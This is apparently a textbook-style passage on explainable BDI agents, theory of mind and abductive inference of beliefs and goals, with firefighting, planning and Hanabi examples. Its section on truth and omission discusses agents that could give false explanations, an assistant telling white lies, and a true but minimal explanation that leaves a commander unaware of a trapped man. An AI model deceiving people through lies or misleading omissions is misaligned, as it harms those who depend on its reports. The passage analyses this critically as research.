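When speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can use a model of the listener's mind to choose a true statement that will help the listener. Often that statement explains something the speaker has just done. For example, Harbers et al. designed virtual colleagues for training exercises that explain their behaviour to the trainee afterwards. The trainee can then compare the beliefs and goals he ascribed to the characters with the ones they had, and see where he misread them.

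### Reasons from the agent's own record

Consider a firefighting agent in such an exercise, with two plan rules for dealing with a fire:

```
+!handle(fire) : near(gas_tank)     <- leave(building); cool(gas_tank).
+!handle(fire) : not near(gas_tank) <- find(victims); put_out(fire).
```

The agent enters a building, notices a gas tank close to the flames and comes out again. Somebody asks why. If the program logs what made the interpreter select the first rule, the agent has a list of its reasons:

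- the belief that a gas tank was near
- the goal of handling the fire
- the next step in the plan, cooling the tank from outside
- the rule that connects them

The agent reads these reasons from its log, so it doesn't need abduction to explain its own action. An observer who only saw the agent come out would have to guess whether it had found a gas tank, run low on air or received an order to withdraw. An agent without a log would also have to guess its own reasons, and could guess wrong.

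A complete log of an agent's reasoning is a poor explanation because it contains more than people want to hear. An agent may handle a fire to protect the street, which serves a further goal, and each goal comes with its own beliefs. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues point out that explanations derived directly from an agent's reasoning require nothing beyond the agent model, but they question the quality of those explanations.

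In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) compared four algorithms that generate different types of explanation from an agent's beliefs and goals. They asked 20 trainees which explanations they found most useful, and used the answers to discuss when to give each type. The sample was small, and trainees' opinions of an explanation do not show how much they learned from it.

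Beliefs and goals do not always explain why an agent did one thing rather than another. Suppose the agent has a third rule, also for fires near a gas tank, which is to close the valve. "There was a gas tank" then explains why it did something about the tank, but not why it left. People explain such choices by also citing what psychologists call valuings, which express a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome. Researchers have given BDI agents a representation of valuings so that they can do the same. The firefighting agent might say that it would rather lose the building than risk an explosion with its crew inside. This explanation is honest only if the valuing played a part in the agent's choice. If the interpreter picked between the two rules at random, the agent has no further reason to give, and any valuing it cited would be made up.

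### Finding what the listener lacks

Two people watch the agent come out. Rosa, the commander, knows the rule that gas tanks mean retreat, but she cannot see the tank from the street. Tim, a trainee, can see the tank on a camera but has not learned the rule. Telling Rosa the rule or Tim about the tank would be accurate but useless, because they already know those things.

The agent can store what it believes about them as `believes` entries:

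```
believes(rosa, inference(leaves(agent), near(gas_tank))).
believes(tim,  near(gas_tank)).
```

The first entry means that Rosa would conclude that the agent will leave if she believed a gas tank was nearby. She does not yet believe this. Tim does, but he would not draw the same conclusion from it. The agent therefore looks for the smallest addition to each person's beliefs from which its action would follow.

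This search is abduction. For Rosa, the statement to derive is `believes(rosa, leaves(agent))`, the background theory is the agent's model of her, and the abducibles are the reasons in the agent's log, each treated as something she could come to believe. Working backwards from the statement, the agent finds that deriving it requires an inference and a premise, checks which of them Rosa already has, and tells her the other.

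| Listener | Knows the rule | Knows about the tank | What the agent should say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Yes | No | "There is a gas tank near the fire." |
| Tim | No | Yes | "I leave a building when a gas tank is near the fire." |
| A passer-by | No | No | Both statements |
| A colleague who was inside | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The abducibles have to come from the log, because a search through Rosa's beliefs tests only whether the action would make sense to her. Suppose the agent left because its air was running low, and there happened to be a gas tank as well. Rosa would be satisfied to hear about the tank, but it was not why the agent left. The log would expose the error because it shows that the agent selected a rule about air.

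The agent also has to decide whether to cite the tank or its belief in the tank. If the object turns out to be a water heater, "There was a gas tank" is false, but "I believed there was a gas tank" is still true and explains the action equally well, because the rule tested only the agent's belief. Citing the belief requires second-order theory of mind, since the agent has to consider what Rosa believes about the agent's beliefs.

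### Explanation as a change of belief

*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) gives a general account of explanations fitted to a listener. In its example, three people share a house with a hole in the roof. It rains in the night and the floor gets wet. Bob helped find the hole but slept in a windowless room, so he does not know about the rain. Tom came home in the rain but has been away and does not know about the hole. Mary knows all this. She explains the wet floor to Bob by telling him that it rained, and to Tom by telling him about the hole.

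In their notation, [α]_i φ means that φ is true after agent i revises its beliefs by α. A statement α explains β to agent i when

[α]_i (B_i β ∧ ¬B_i ⊥).

Here ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so the formula requires that i, after accepting α, believes β and still has consistent beliefs. Mary cannot observe Bob's beliefs directly, so she relies on her belief that the formula holds for him. If she is wrong about what he believes or how he changes his mind, her explanation may fail.

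The definition by Shvo and colleagues differs from ordinary abduction because it lets an explanation revise the listener's beliefs instead of only adding to them. Suppose Rosa has a floor plan that shows no gas tank, and she believes there is none. An ordinary abductive explanation has to be consistent with what she already believes, so it could not include the claim that there is a tank. Under the new definition, she can stop trusting the floor plan and accept that the tank exists. Shvo and colleagues prove that, given standard principles of belief revision, explanations that only add to a listener's beliefs still count.

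The definition also allows irrelevant explanations. Rosa saw the agent come out, so she already believes that it left. If someone tells her that Paris is in France, she still believes that it left and her beliefs stay consistent, so the remark meets the definition. This problem doesn't arise with the housemates because Bob and Tom start out believing that the floor is dry. But people usually ask "why?" about something they have already noticed. To answer them, the agent has to set the observation aside and check whether the action would follow from the rest of the listener's beliefs. It also has to exclude the conclusion itself as an explanation, since telling Bob "the floor is wet" would make him believe that the floor is wet. For the firefighting agent, restricting the abducibles to logged reasons excludes the conclusion.

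Several statements may pass the test, and Shvo and colleagues propose three standards for choosing among them. The explainer should believe the statement, it should contain no more than the listener needs, and the listener should find it plausible. For example, Bob will more readily accept that it rained than that Alan Turing came by at night and spilled water on the floor.

Mary can make different mistakes if her model of Bob is inaccurate. If she forgets that he knows about the hole, she tells him about both the hole and the rain. This explanation is longer than necessary but works. If she confuses him with Tom, she tells him only about the hole, and he still does not see why the floor is wet. If she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, she says nothing. An agent unsure of its model might therefore do better to say slightly too much, or to ask first.

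What Mary should say also depends on who is listening. If Bob and Tom are both in the room, she has to mention both the rain and the hole to explain the floor to them. If she wants only Bob to understand, she can mention only the rain, since this tells Tom nothing new. Shvo and colleagues leave open how a program should store or revise beliefs so that their account can cover people and neural networks as well as logic programs. They suggest that existing abductive reasoning systems could be extended to implement the account in the simplest cases.

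### Repairing a listener's model of a plan

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) offers a more detailed procedure, drawn from research on automated planning. It starts from two models of the same task, the one a robot plans with and the one a human thinks it plans with. Each model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of every action. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, meaning that it has the lowest total cost, but it may look wasteful or impossible in the human's. An explanation is a set of corrections that each bring the human's model closer to the robot's and together make the plan optimal there too. Because the plan must be optimal and not just workable, the explanation also shows why the robot didn't choose a different one.

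Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to carry a block to another place. Fetch picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives across and puts the block down. The human sees no point in tucking the arm. In fact Fetch may topple over unless its arm is tucked and its torso lowered, and the tucking action does both. The human knows none of this, so the models differ in three ways:

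1. Driving requires a tucked arm.
2. Driving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Chakraborti and colleagues call the first correction alone a "minimally complete" explanation, the shortest one that makes the plan look like the best available. But if the human later learns of the second requirement and still does not know that tucking lowers the torso, Fetch will seem to have left out a step. A "minimally monotonic" explanation is the shortest one that no later correction can overturn. Here it consists of the second and third corrections, which makes it longer, but it suits people who will work with the robot for some time.

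To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the human's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is the best one in the corrected model. In four problems about stacking blocks, where the human's and robot's models differed in ten ways, two or three corrections were enough. In a delivery task with five differences, the program needed four or five, so the length of the explanation depends heavily on the task. The search can also be slow, because the program has to find the best plan again for each model it considers. For one stacking problem, it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

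A BDI agent should have an easier job because it takes its plans from a library and does not claim that they are optimal. It only has to check whether the rules and beliefs the listener ascribes to it would select the action it is explaining. If they would also select some other action, the agent needs to give a further reason, such as a valuing.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach on people. In the first part of the study, 22 participants played a robot in a building damaged by a disaster and explained its routes to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's outdated map. Twelve had to convince the teammate that each route was correct and the best one, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as they could, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People can evidently find such explanations,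 but the study gives little evidence that they prefer them, since the second group was following an instruction.

Some participants also left out facts that the teammate could infer from watching the robot complete its route. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive down a corridor knows that the corridor isn't blocked. Rosa could similarly infer from the agent's exit that there was a gas tank, but low air could also explain the exit, so the agent still helps by telling her the reason.

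In the second part, 27 participants took the human commander's place and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone who received a complete explanation was looking at an optimal route and could have answered correctly just by trusting the robot. The better evidence is that participants also tended to judge correctly when the explanation showed only that a route would work, not that it was the best.

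The commanders asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map. The method assumes that a person with the right model will see that the plan is best, but those who asked were apparently not sure. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the requests partly to the effort of checking a route and propose accounting for that effort. Several explanations can also tie for the shortest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value them differently even when they are formally equivalent.

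A listener may also know better than the explainer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes RADAR, a planning assistant for fire commanders. In one demonstration, RADAR proposes alerting the fire chief several times, and the commander asks why. It answers that its model requires alerting the chief before sending out large engines or rescuers. She accepts this for the rescuers but not for the engines, so RADAR corrects its model and makes a new plan. A BDI agent could correct a faulty plan rule in the same way.

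### Explaining without being asked

In the cases so far, someone has noticed something odd and asked about it. An agent that models its listener can also look for beliefs of the listener's that contradict its own. Shvo and colleagues call β a discrepancy when one agent believes β and another believes ¬β. The explainer can only act on discrepancies it recognises, so it may miss one if it is wrong about what the listener believes.

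In TOMA, the design that condenses many beliefs into concepts like trust, Erdogan and colleagues use such discrepancies to help a human partner. Their software doctor detects that a patient has lied about his health and infers that he does not trust the human doctor, who thinks he does. The software warns her about his distrust and about her interview notes, and suggests consulting another doctor. It can also give reasons for the warning, such as the shortness of the interview.

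If the software believes that she distrusts it only because she doesn't know what it can do, it demonstrates its abilities. When it accepts her diagnosis over its own, it can tell her that it would normally have argued but deferred to her experience. Without that explanation, she might take its silence for agreement.

In this hypothetical case, one of the software's rules shows how an unprompted explanation can go wrong. The software infers distrust from any lie, but Erdogan and colleagues mention that the patient may have lied out of shame, and a patient can be ashamed and still trust his doctor. If so, the software would mistakenly tell her that he distrusts her, giving her a reason to doubt him that she did not have before.

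### Truth as an extra condition

The search for an explanation closely resembles the backward search that Donald, the car dealer, could use to find a persuasive remark. Writing L for the speaker's model of the listener and Δ for what the speaker tells her:

- Explaining: find a Δ such that the action follows from L and Δ, and the speaker believes everything in Δ.
- Deceiving: find a Δ such that a conclusion the speaker believes to be false follows from L and Δ.

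The firefighting agent could falsely tell Rosa that the roof was about to collapse, and she would find its exit reasonable. The truth condition is an integrity constraint that rules this out. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) note that a planner without the condition could offer explanations it knows to be untrue. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get him to eat healthily.

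*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* observes that telling the truth may be easier to compute than lying, because a truthful program searches only the real differences between the two models, while a lying program can change anything. Ten differences give 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of corrections, but if a lying program can alter any of fifty statements, there are 2^50 possible sets, or more than a quadrillion. However, the search stops at the first explanation that works, and a lie may be shorter than the truth. If the truth takes three corrections out of ten, the program may have to try up to 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 sets, whereas finding a lie that needs only one change takes at most fifty tries.

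Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about a lie of this sort. In an imagined rescue, rubble has blocked several passages, and one teammate is taking a long way round. He could explain his route truthfully by reporting all the blockages, or he could say that a certain door is blocked, which is false but accounts for the whole route. Some participants considered two human teammates, others a robot explaining itself to a human, and others a human explaining himself to a robot. About 60% approved of the lie when the listener was a robot. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, approval persisted only for lies to robots. Participants were judging a story in which the lie is sure to help, whereas in a real building the liar might be wrong about that, and a rescuer might need the door.

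The participants were more tolerant of the summary that the left and right halves of the floor were not connected on that side, which was true but had played no part in the planning. Only 15% objected to one human teammate giving it to another. The summary is not the reason for the route by the standard of the log, but it is more honest than citing a gas tank when the real reason was low air, because it describes the same blockages that determined the route.

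### True explanations that mislead

A short explanation works because the listener fills in the rest, but some of what she fills in may be false. For this reason, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* raises the possibility that minimal explanations are "lies by omission". Chakraborti and colleagues defend omissions by noting that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. Learning Newton's physics first is unlikely to harm a pupil, but an incomplete explanation might harm a fire commander.

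Suppose Rosa thinks the agent's rule is to leave when a gas tank is near *and the building is empty*, and she wrongly believes the building is empty. The actual rule is to leave when a gas tank is near, whether or not anyone is inside, and the agent knows that a man is still on the second floor. The agent looks for the smallest addition to Rosa's beliefs that would make its exit follow from them, and tells her that there is a gas tank near the fire. This explanation is true, gives the agent's actual reason, and is as short as possible. Rosa accepts it, still believes the building is empty, and sends nobody in.

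Giving a monotonic explanation would not save the man either. Such an explanation must keep the agent's exit from becoming puzzling again after any later discovery, so the agent would add that it leaves whether or not the building is empty. It would still not mention the man, because its exit would make sense to Rosa whether or not he was inside. Both searches select facts relevant to the agent's action rather than the facts Rosa needs to decide what to do.

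Whether the agent deceived her depends on why it left the man out, since its words are the same either way. It deceived her if it left him out so that she would not send it back inside, but not if it never considered what she would conclude about the building.

The agent can guard against this with a further check. After choosing an explanation, it runs its model of Rosa forwards to predict what she will do next, then runs it again with her false beliefs corrected. In the first run she stands her crew down, and in the second she sends them to the second floor, so the agent should tell her about the man. A false belief about the colour of the front door would not change her actions, so the agent need not correct it. The check takes extra computation for every belief on which the agent and Rosa disagree, and it requires the agent to know her goals and plan rules as well as her beliefs.

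## Inferring beliefs and goals from observed actions

An observer who sees the firefighting agent leave the building cannot read its log and, unless the agent explains itself, must infer its reasons from its actions. Plan recognition is the task of finding the plan behind a series of observed actions. Huber, Durfee and Wellman (1994), in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, point out that agents need it when communication is impossible or takes too many resources. They also need it when the other side has strong reason to lie, as in combat.

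### Recognising an enemy pilot's plan

Rao and Murray (1994), in *Multi-Agent Mental-State Recognition and its Application to Air-Combat Modelling*, extended a BDI interpreter so that simulated pilots could recognise what their opponents were trying to do. In their example, two blue aircraft meet two red ones. In a cut-off intercept, the attackers stay together and move off to one side of the enemy before attacking. In a pincer intercept, they separate and attack from both sides. The blue leader wants to know which intercept the red aircraft have chosen, because he will answer a pincer with a cut-off and vice versa.

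The blue leader infers what red is doing by running red's plans in a recognition mode, which replaces each action with an observation. Where red's plan has the step "get within range on the left", the blue leader's version waits until he sees a red aircraft there. An agent pursuing a goal can try one plan and then another, but an observer doesn't know which plan the other agent chose, so it has to run all of them at once. An agent also gives up a plan when a necessary step fails, whereas an observer that hasn't yet seen a step keeps waiting, because the other agent may still take it. Rao and Murray suggest a time limit on this wait.

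Once the blue leader has seen one red aircraft close in on the left and the other on the right, the recognition plan for a pincer is complete. He adds the belief that the red leader wants to carry out a pincer from the left. One of his own plans bases his next move on that belief, so he begins a cut-off intercept.

In Rao and Murray's model, a pilot who has a plan for recognising a pincer manoeuvre will still miss one unless he has already adopted the goal of looking for it. They call this attentiveness and regard it as an advantage, because a pilot has little time and may need to drop the recognition task to evade another aircraft. Earlier methods, such as Henry Kautz's, started from the observations and built an explanation for whatever turned up. They did not need a target specified in advance, but they could not save effort by ignoring unlikely possibilities.

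The approach assumes that the observer knows the other agents' plans correctly and completely, and that it has only a few to consider at any moment. In the example, the blue leader also needs a recognition version of each plan. Huber and colleagues wanted a uniform procedure for converting plans into recognition versions, rather than a special technique for each set of plans. Rao and Murray say that an observer can infer beliefs as well as desires from a record of the recognition process, but in their example it infers only a desire.

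### From actions to goals and beliefs

Sindlar, Dastani and colleagues (2008), in *Mental State Abduction of BDI-Based Agents*, introduced a method that returns a goal and a belief together. It works from the actor's plan rules, which they write in the form

n : γ ← β | π

Rule n has the plan π and suits the goal γ if the agent believes β. In Jason, the goal, belief and plan are called the rule's trigger, context and body. The plan can include actions, tests of the agent's own beliefs or goals, choices and loops. An observer can see the actions but not the tests, which take place inside the agent.

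The next step is to list what someone watching the plan could see. Sindlar, Dastani and Meyer (2011), in *Programming Mental State Abduction*, call the results the plan's observable sequences, OS(π), and build them up from its parts:

- An action gives a sequence containing just that action.
- A test gives the empty sequence, since there is nothing to see.
- "Do π₁, then π₂" gives each sequence of π₁ followed by each sequence of π₂.
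- A choice between π₁ and π₂ gives the sequences of both.
- A loop gives the sequences for no repetitions, one repetition, two, and so on.

The second item corrects an apparent slip in the paper, which gives a test no sequences at all. Taken literally, that would remove some branches of a plan. Suppose a plan is to fetch money if necessary and then watch a film. The branch in which the agent already has money contains nothing visible before the film, so it would contribute no sequence. Only the sequence with the trip for money would remain, but the paper's own example includes both.

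Mental state abduction can now be defined. Let R be the actor's rules and δ the actions that the observer has seen so far, in order. Then

msa_R(δ) = {(γ, β) | R contains a rule n : γ ← β | π, and some sequence in OS(π) begins with δ}.

The definition returns every pair of a goal and a belief whose plan could have begun with the observed actions. Mary did this informally when she heard John open the tap. His plans for quenching his thirst and for washing his hands both begin that way, so the definition returns both pairs. If she then hears him drink, only the pair with the goal of quenching his thirst remains.

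### What a plan rule implies

An agent that is busy with another plan does not apply a new plan rule, even if it has the right goal and belief. John may therefore want to quench his thirst and believe he has a glass, yet not open the tap, even if he has a rule for doing so. Sindlar and colleagues informally read plan rules as ordinary implications in 2008, but in 2011 they gave this reason for rejecting that reading.

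The mistake matters because an implication can also be used in reverse. If John is thirsty and has a glass but is halfway through washing the dishes, he does not start on his drink. Under the mistaken reading, Mary could deduce that he is not thirsty or does not think he has a glass, but both possibilities would be false. The same error occurs when two rules apply and the agent chooses one over the other, as John did when he went for soda first.

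Sindlar and colleagues therefore reverse the implication. If John *applied* the rule, then he had the goal, held the belief, and adopted the plan. The way the interpreter works guarantees all three, since it would not otherwise have selected the rule. The observer abduces that the actor applied a particular rule, then deduces the actor's mental state from that. Sindlar and colleagues remark that "applied rule abduction" would be a better name for the method.

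With this method, the only uncertainty is which rule John applied. If Mary identifies the rule correctly, she is also right about his goal and belief. However, she cannot infer anything from his inaction, which is a loss in some cases. For example, Ben learned something about the weather when Ann left without her umbrella, but an observer using this method could not have.

To turn the idea into a logical theory, Sindlar and colleagues write r(n, c) for "the agent applied rule n and is following path c through its plan". A plan that contains a choice has more than one path. The r(n, c) statements are the only abducibles. For each one, the theory contains one implication to the goal and belief, and another to the actions an observer could see at each position.

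The theory also needs a constraint that no two of these statements hold together. Without it, the observer could explain almost anything by mixing rules. Suppose John has one plan to open the tap and drink water, and another to open the refrigerator and drink soda. Mary sees him open the tap and drink soda. Neither plan explains both actions, but the two combined would. Under the constraint, Mary can't combine them, so she has no explanation.

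Sindlar and colleagues prove that under this constraint every explanation consists of exactly one rule application. They also prove that abduction from the theory gives the same goals and beliefs as the definition of msa (with the correction above). These results show that the method is abduction as logicians define it, so existing abduction software could be used for it. They do not measure how often the observer is right about the actor.

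### Generating candidates and striking them out

They chose software for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the solutions to a problem are sets of statements. The programmer writes rules and constraints, and a solver looks for "answer sets", which satisfy every rule and contain only statements that the rules support. A program may have one answer set, several or none. This suits abduction because rival explanations appear as different answer sets, and a new observation can remove some of them.

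Sindlar and colleagues illustrate the method with a character in a life-simulation game, who has two plan rules. With the names slightly changed, they are:

```
1 : seen_film <- film_showing |
      enter_mall;
      if B(not have_cash) then withdraw_cash else skip;
      watch_film

2 : have_book <- good_book or not film_showing |
      enter_mall;
      if B(not have_cash) then withdraw_cash else skip;
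      buy_book
```

The character goes to the shopping mall to see a film if it believes one is showing. It goes there for a book if it believes there is a good one, or if it does not believe the film is showing. In both cases it tests its beliefs about cash on arrival and visits the cash machine if necessary. Each plan therefore has two paths, which makes four candidates:

| Candidate | Rule | What an observer would see |
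|---|---|---|
| 1 | Film | Enter mall, withdraw cash, watch film |
| 2 | Film | Enter mall, watch film |
| 3 | Book | Enter mall, withdraw cash, buy book |
| 4 | Book | Enter mall, buy book |

Here is a fragment of the observer's program, again with more readable names:

```
1 { applied(1,1), applied(1,2), applied(2,3), applied(2,4) } 1.
2 { goal(seen_film), bel(film_showing) } 2             :- applied(1,2).
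2 { fits(enter_mall,1), fits(watch_film,2) } 2         :- applied(1,2).
seen(enter_mall,1).
:- seen(A,T), not fits(A,T).
```

The first line generates the candidates. The numbers outside the braces are a minimum and a maximum, so the solver must choose exactly one of the four. The next two lines define what follows from choosing candidate 2, which is that the goal and the belief both hold and the two actions fit in first and second place. The other candidates have their own lines. The fourth line records an observation. The last line is a constraint because it has no conclusion, and it eliminates any candidate under which an action seen at position T does not fit there.

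This program assumes each possible explanation in turn and discards those that fail, whereas a definition of abduction normally states what an explanation must be like and leaves the reasoner to construct one. Sindlar and colleagues therefore call the program "deconstructive". They prove that it has an answer set containing a hypothesis and the observations exactly when the hypothesis is an abductive explanation of those observations. The translation from plan rules is mechanical, so a developer who changes a character's rules can produce the new observer program without writing any recognition plans by hand.

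Answer set programming is less suited to complicated conditions. An "and" inside an "or" inside a "not" needs separate rules to take apart each level of nesting. Sindlar and colleagues accept this because the actor's rules are fixed in advance, so the deepest level is known. The number of paths could be a bigger problem. A plan with ten independent yes-or-no tests, each leading to different actions, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate paths.

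### A trip to the shopping mall

The observer sees the character enter the mall. All four candidates begin with this action, so this observation rules out none of them. The character may want to see the film and believe that it is showing, or it may want a book.

If the character wants a book, its reason is also unclear, because the condition in the second rule is an "or". The character may believe there is a good book, or not believe the film is showing, or both. The solver lists these three cases separately, so the four candidates give eight answer sets, one for each of the two film paths and three for each of the two book paths.

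Next the observer sees the character watch the film. Only candidate 2 has watching the film in second place, so one answer set is left. The observer concludes three things:

- The character had the goal of seeing the film.
- It believed that the film was showing.
- It believed that it had cash.

The original definition returns only the goal and belief in the rule's conditions, but the belief about cash comes from the test inside the plan. The character went straight to the film without visiting the cash machine, so the test for lacking cash must have failed. To handle such inferences, the program numbers the moments between actions. The goal and the belief about the film belong to moment 0, before the character entered the mall, and the belief about cash belongs to moment 1, after it entered. Without the numbers, a plan to check that a machine is on and then switch it off would seem to leave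 the agent still believing that the machine is on. The numbers also let the program rule out a path whose tests contradict each other when no action between them could have changed the result.

If the character's second action is instead to withdraw cash, candidates 1 and 3 remain, one for the film and one for the book. The observer cannot yet tell which goal the character has, but can already conclude that it did not believe it had cash at moment 1, because this is true in both candidates. The character may have thought its purse was empty or may never have considered the matter, since the program records only that it lacks the belief "I have cash".

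In these steps, the observer doesn't use its own view of the facts. If it knows that the cinema cancelled the film this morning and sees the character enter the mall, it can still ascribe to the character the false belief that the film is showing. As with Sally and the toy, this is possible because the rules test only what the actor believes.

Anything the character says about itself can also serve as evidence. Sindlar and colleagues point out that an observer can treat goals and beliefs as observations, just as it treats actions. If the character enters the mall and mentions that it wants a book, an observer that trusts it can rule out candidates 1 and 2.

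### Missed actions, unknown rules and mixed plans

The conclusion about cash depends on the observer having seen everything. If the observer looked away for a minute after the character entered the mall, the character could have visited the cash machine unseen, which makes Candidate 1 possible again. The observer can still infer the goal and the belief about the film, because both film paths share them, but can no longer infer the belief about cash.

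In their 2008 paper, Sindlar and colleagues allow for this with three explanatory strategies, each assuming something different about what the observer can perceive. When observation is incomplete, the observed actions can match a plan with gaps where the observer missed something, rather than having to match an unbroken sequence from its start. If gaps can come anywhere, seeing only that the character watches the film is enough to identify the goal. Under complete observation, the same evidence would have no explanation, since no plan begins with watching the film. But allowing gaps also lets in more candidates, and an observer that has missed a lot will often be left with most of the rule library as possible explanations. The 2011 program covers only complete observation, although Sindlar and colleagues say that the earlier matching relations could be added to it.

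Both papers assume that the observer knows all the rules that could account for the actions. Suppose the character has a third rule, to enter the mall and watch whatever is on when it wants to spend time with a friend. An observer without this rule will conclude that the character wanted to see the film, with no sign of the mistake. If the character does something that fits none of the known rules, such as entering the mall and feeding the pigeons, the program has no answer set. This is more useful because the observer can see that its model is incomplete.

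The remaining assumption in the 2011 paper is that an actor has only one active plan at a time and carries out its actions one after another. Many BDI agents, including those written in Jason, can alternate between plans. A character with both goals might enter the mall, buy a book and then watch the film, and the observer could not explain this reasonable sequence of actions.

John's search for a drink causes a similar problem, although he never follows two plans at once. No single plan takes him from the empty refrigerator to the tap. Allowing for gaps does not help, because the problem is an extra action rather than a missing one. Mary would have to recognise that he had given up and start matching again from the tap, but she cannot tell from the definition where one plan ends and the next begins. Rao and Murray's pilots can handle this better, since an observer in recognition mode can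 keep waiting for the steps of one plan while other things happen.

The rule language is also simpler than the ones programmers use. Its plans contain no subgoals, which John's soda plan needed, and its rules contain no variables, so "buy any book" must be written as a separate rule for each book. A developer could expand a small, ordinary Jason program into this form, but doing so would multiply the candidates.

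### Characters in games

Sindlar and colleagues had computer games in mind, where these assumptions are easier to satisfy because the developers write the characters' plan rules and can give them to an observing character. Statistical methods of plan recognition also exist, but Sindlar and colleagues say these need a lot of data from running the game. A game could also let one character read another's belief base directly, without inference, but characters would then never misjudge each other, which would probably not make them more lifelike.

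The aim is to make game characters more believable. Sindlar and colleagues cite earlier work finding that characters seem more believable, and players enjoy a game more, when the characters appear to take account of what others are thinking. They also cite feedback from role-playing gamers who found characters lacking in this respect. For example, a shopkeeper who sees a customer visit the cash machine and walk towards the bookshelves could greet him with a book recommendation instead of a stock phrase.

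Human players are harder to interpret than characters because nobody has written down their plan rules. In *Explaining and Predicting the Behavior of BDI-Based Agents in Games*, Sindlar, Dastani and colleagues (2009) propose that characters use an explicit specification of the game to explain what other players have done and predict what they will do. The specification seems a reasonable substitute for plan rules when the game leaves few sensible ways to reach a goal. In an open world where players wander and experiment, characters could presumably infer much less from it about what players want.

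The evidence for the method is mathematical. Sindlar and colleagues implemented the mall example with existing software, but they do not report how long it took or any trial with players, so it is unknown whether players would notice the difference. They leave integrating such software into demanding games to future work.

### What the observer still has to decide

When several explanations fit the observed actions, mental state abduction lists them without ranking them. After the character enters the mall, the film and the book are equally acceptable, even if it has gone to the cinema every Friday for a year. Counting answer sets would be a poor way to choose, because six of the eight involve the book only as a result of an "or" in the second rule's condition that can be met in three ways. The observer can safely believe only what all the answer sets have in common, which at this point is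 very little. To judge which goal is more likely, it needs probabilities from another source.

An observer could also narrow the list by considering what the actor can know. If the character has just walked past a large sign at the entrance announcing that the film is cancelled, the two film candidates become doubtful. The method cannot take this into account because it uses only rules and actions. Rosa and Tim, who watched the same firefighting agent but knew different things about the building, would get the same list from it.

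The method is also limited to first-order theory of mind. In a comparison of formal models and programs for false-belief tests, Bolander (2016) lists Sindlar's 2011 system as handling beliefs of at most first order, while two of the other five have no fixed limit. An actor's rule can still mention somebody else's belief as if it were an ordinary fact, which makes the restriction less strict. If Donald has a rule for praising a car's safety to customers who he believes care about it, an observer who hears him praise it to Ivan can infer that Donald believes Ivan cares. But the observer cannot work out what Ivan will conclude from Donald's remark, because that would require repeating the abduction from Ivan's position, with Ivan's knowledge of Donald's rules, and the definition includes only one observer.

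Rao and Murray's pilot has a plan whose next step depends on what he recognises. Mental state abduction produces only the list, and the observer has to decide how to use it. For example, if the character believes that the film is showing, the observer must choose whether to believe it too and set off for the cinema. The ascribed beliefs and goals also will not stay correct for long. The character had cash at moment 1 but may have spent the last of it on the ticket, and once it has seen the film, it no longer has the goal that brought it to the mall.

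## Inferring facts about the world from what others do

An observer at the mall who concludes that the character believes the film is showing can adopt that belief too. The observer then learns something about the cinema without looking, by using the character as a sensor. TomAbd, an extension of the BDI design, automates this step. Nieves Montes developed it with Michael Luck, Nardine Osman, Odinaldo Rodrigues and Carles Sierra. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) describes it in full.

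TomAbd explains single actions, whereas mental state abduction matches a series of actions against whole plans. TomAbd infers only the actor's beliefs, not its goals, so it looks for a plan rule's context rather than its trigger. Montes, Luck and colleagues (2024) note in *Combining Theory of Mind and Abductive Reasoning in Agent-Oriented Programming* that the actor need not be a TomAbd agent or even a BDI agent. But the observer needs rules that predict what the actor will do.

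### A hint in Hanabi

Montes tested TomAbd on Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. Players hold their four or five cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight information tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and must point out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and in the version Montes used, a team that loses all three scores zero. Otherwise the score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25.

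A team does not have enough hints to identify every card it plays. Telling a player both the colour and the rank of a card takes two hints, so identifying 25 cards would take about fifty, or somewhat fewer because one hint can cover several cards. The deck has fifty cards, and two players start with ten of them. If they play 25 cards, they can discard at most 17 before the game ends. That gives them at most 29 hints: the original eight, one for each discard, and one for each of the first four completed stacks. Five players get at most 22. A good team therefore has to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

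Suppose Alice, Bob and Cathy are playing and the red stack is at 3. Alice tells Cathy that only her rightmost card is red. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Three red cards are on the stack, which leaves seven, and two of those are 4s. If Cathy can see no other red cards, the chance that hers is a 4 is 2/7, or about 29%. On that basis, she would be unwise to play it.

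But Alice chose to spend a token on this hint. Cathy reasons that Alice would do so only if she wanted Cathy to play the card, and the only red card she can play now is a 4. She concludes that she is holding a red 4. Cathy cannot see the card, but she has learned its rank from the behaviour of Alice, who can.

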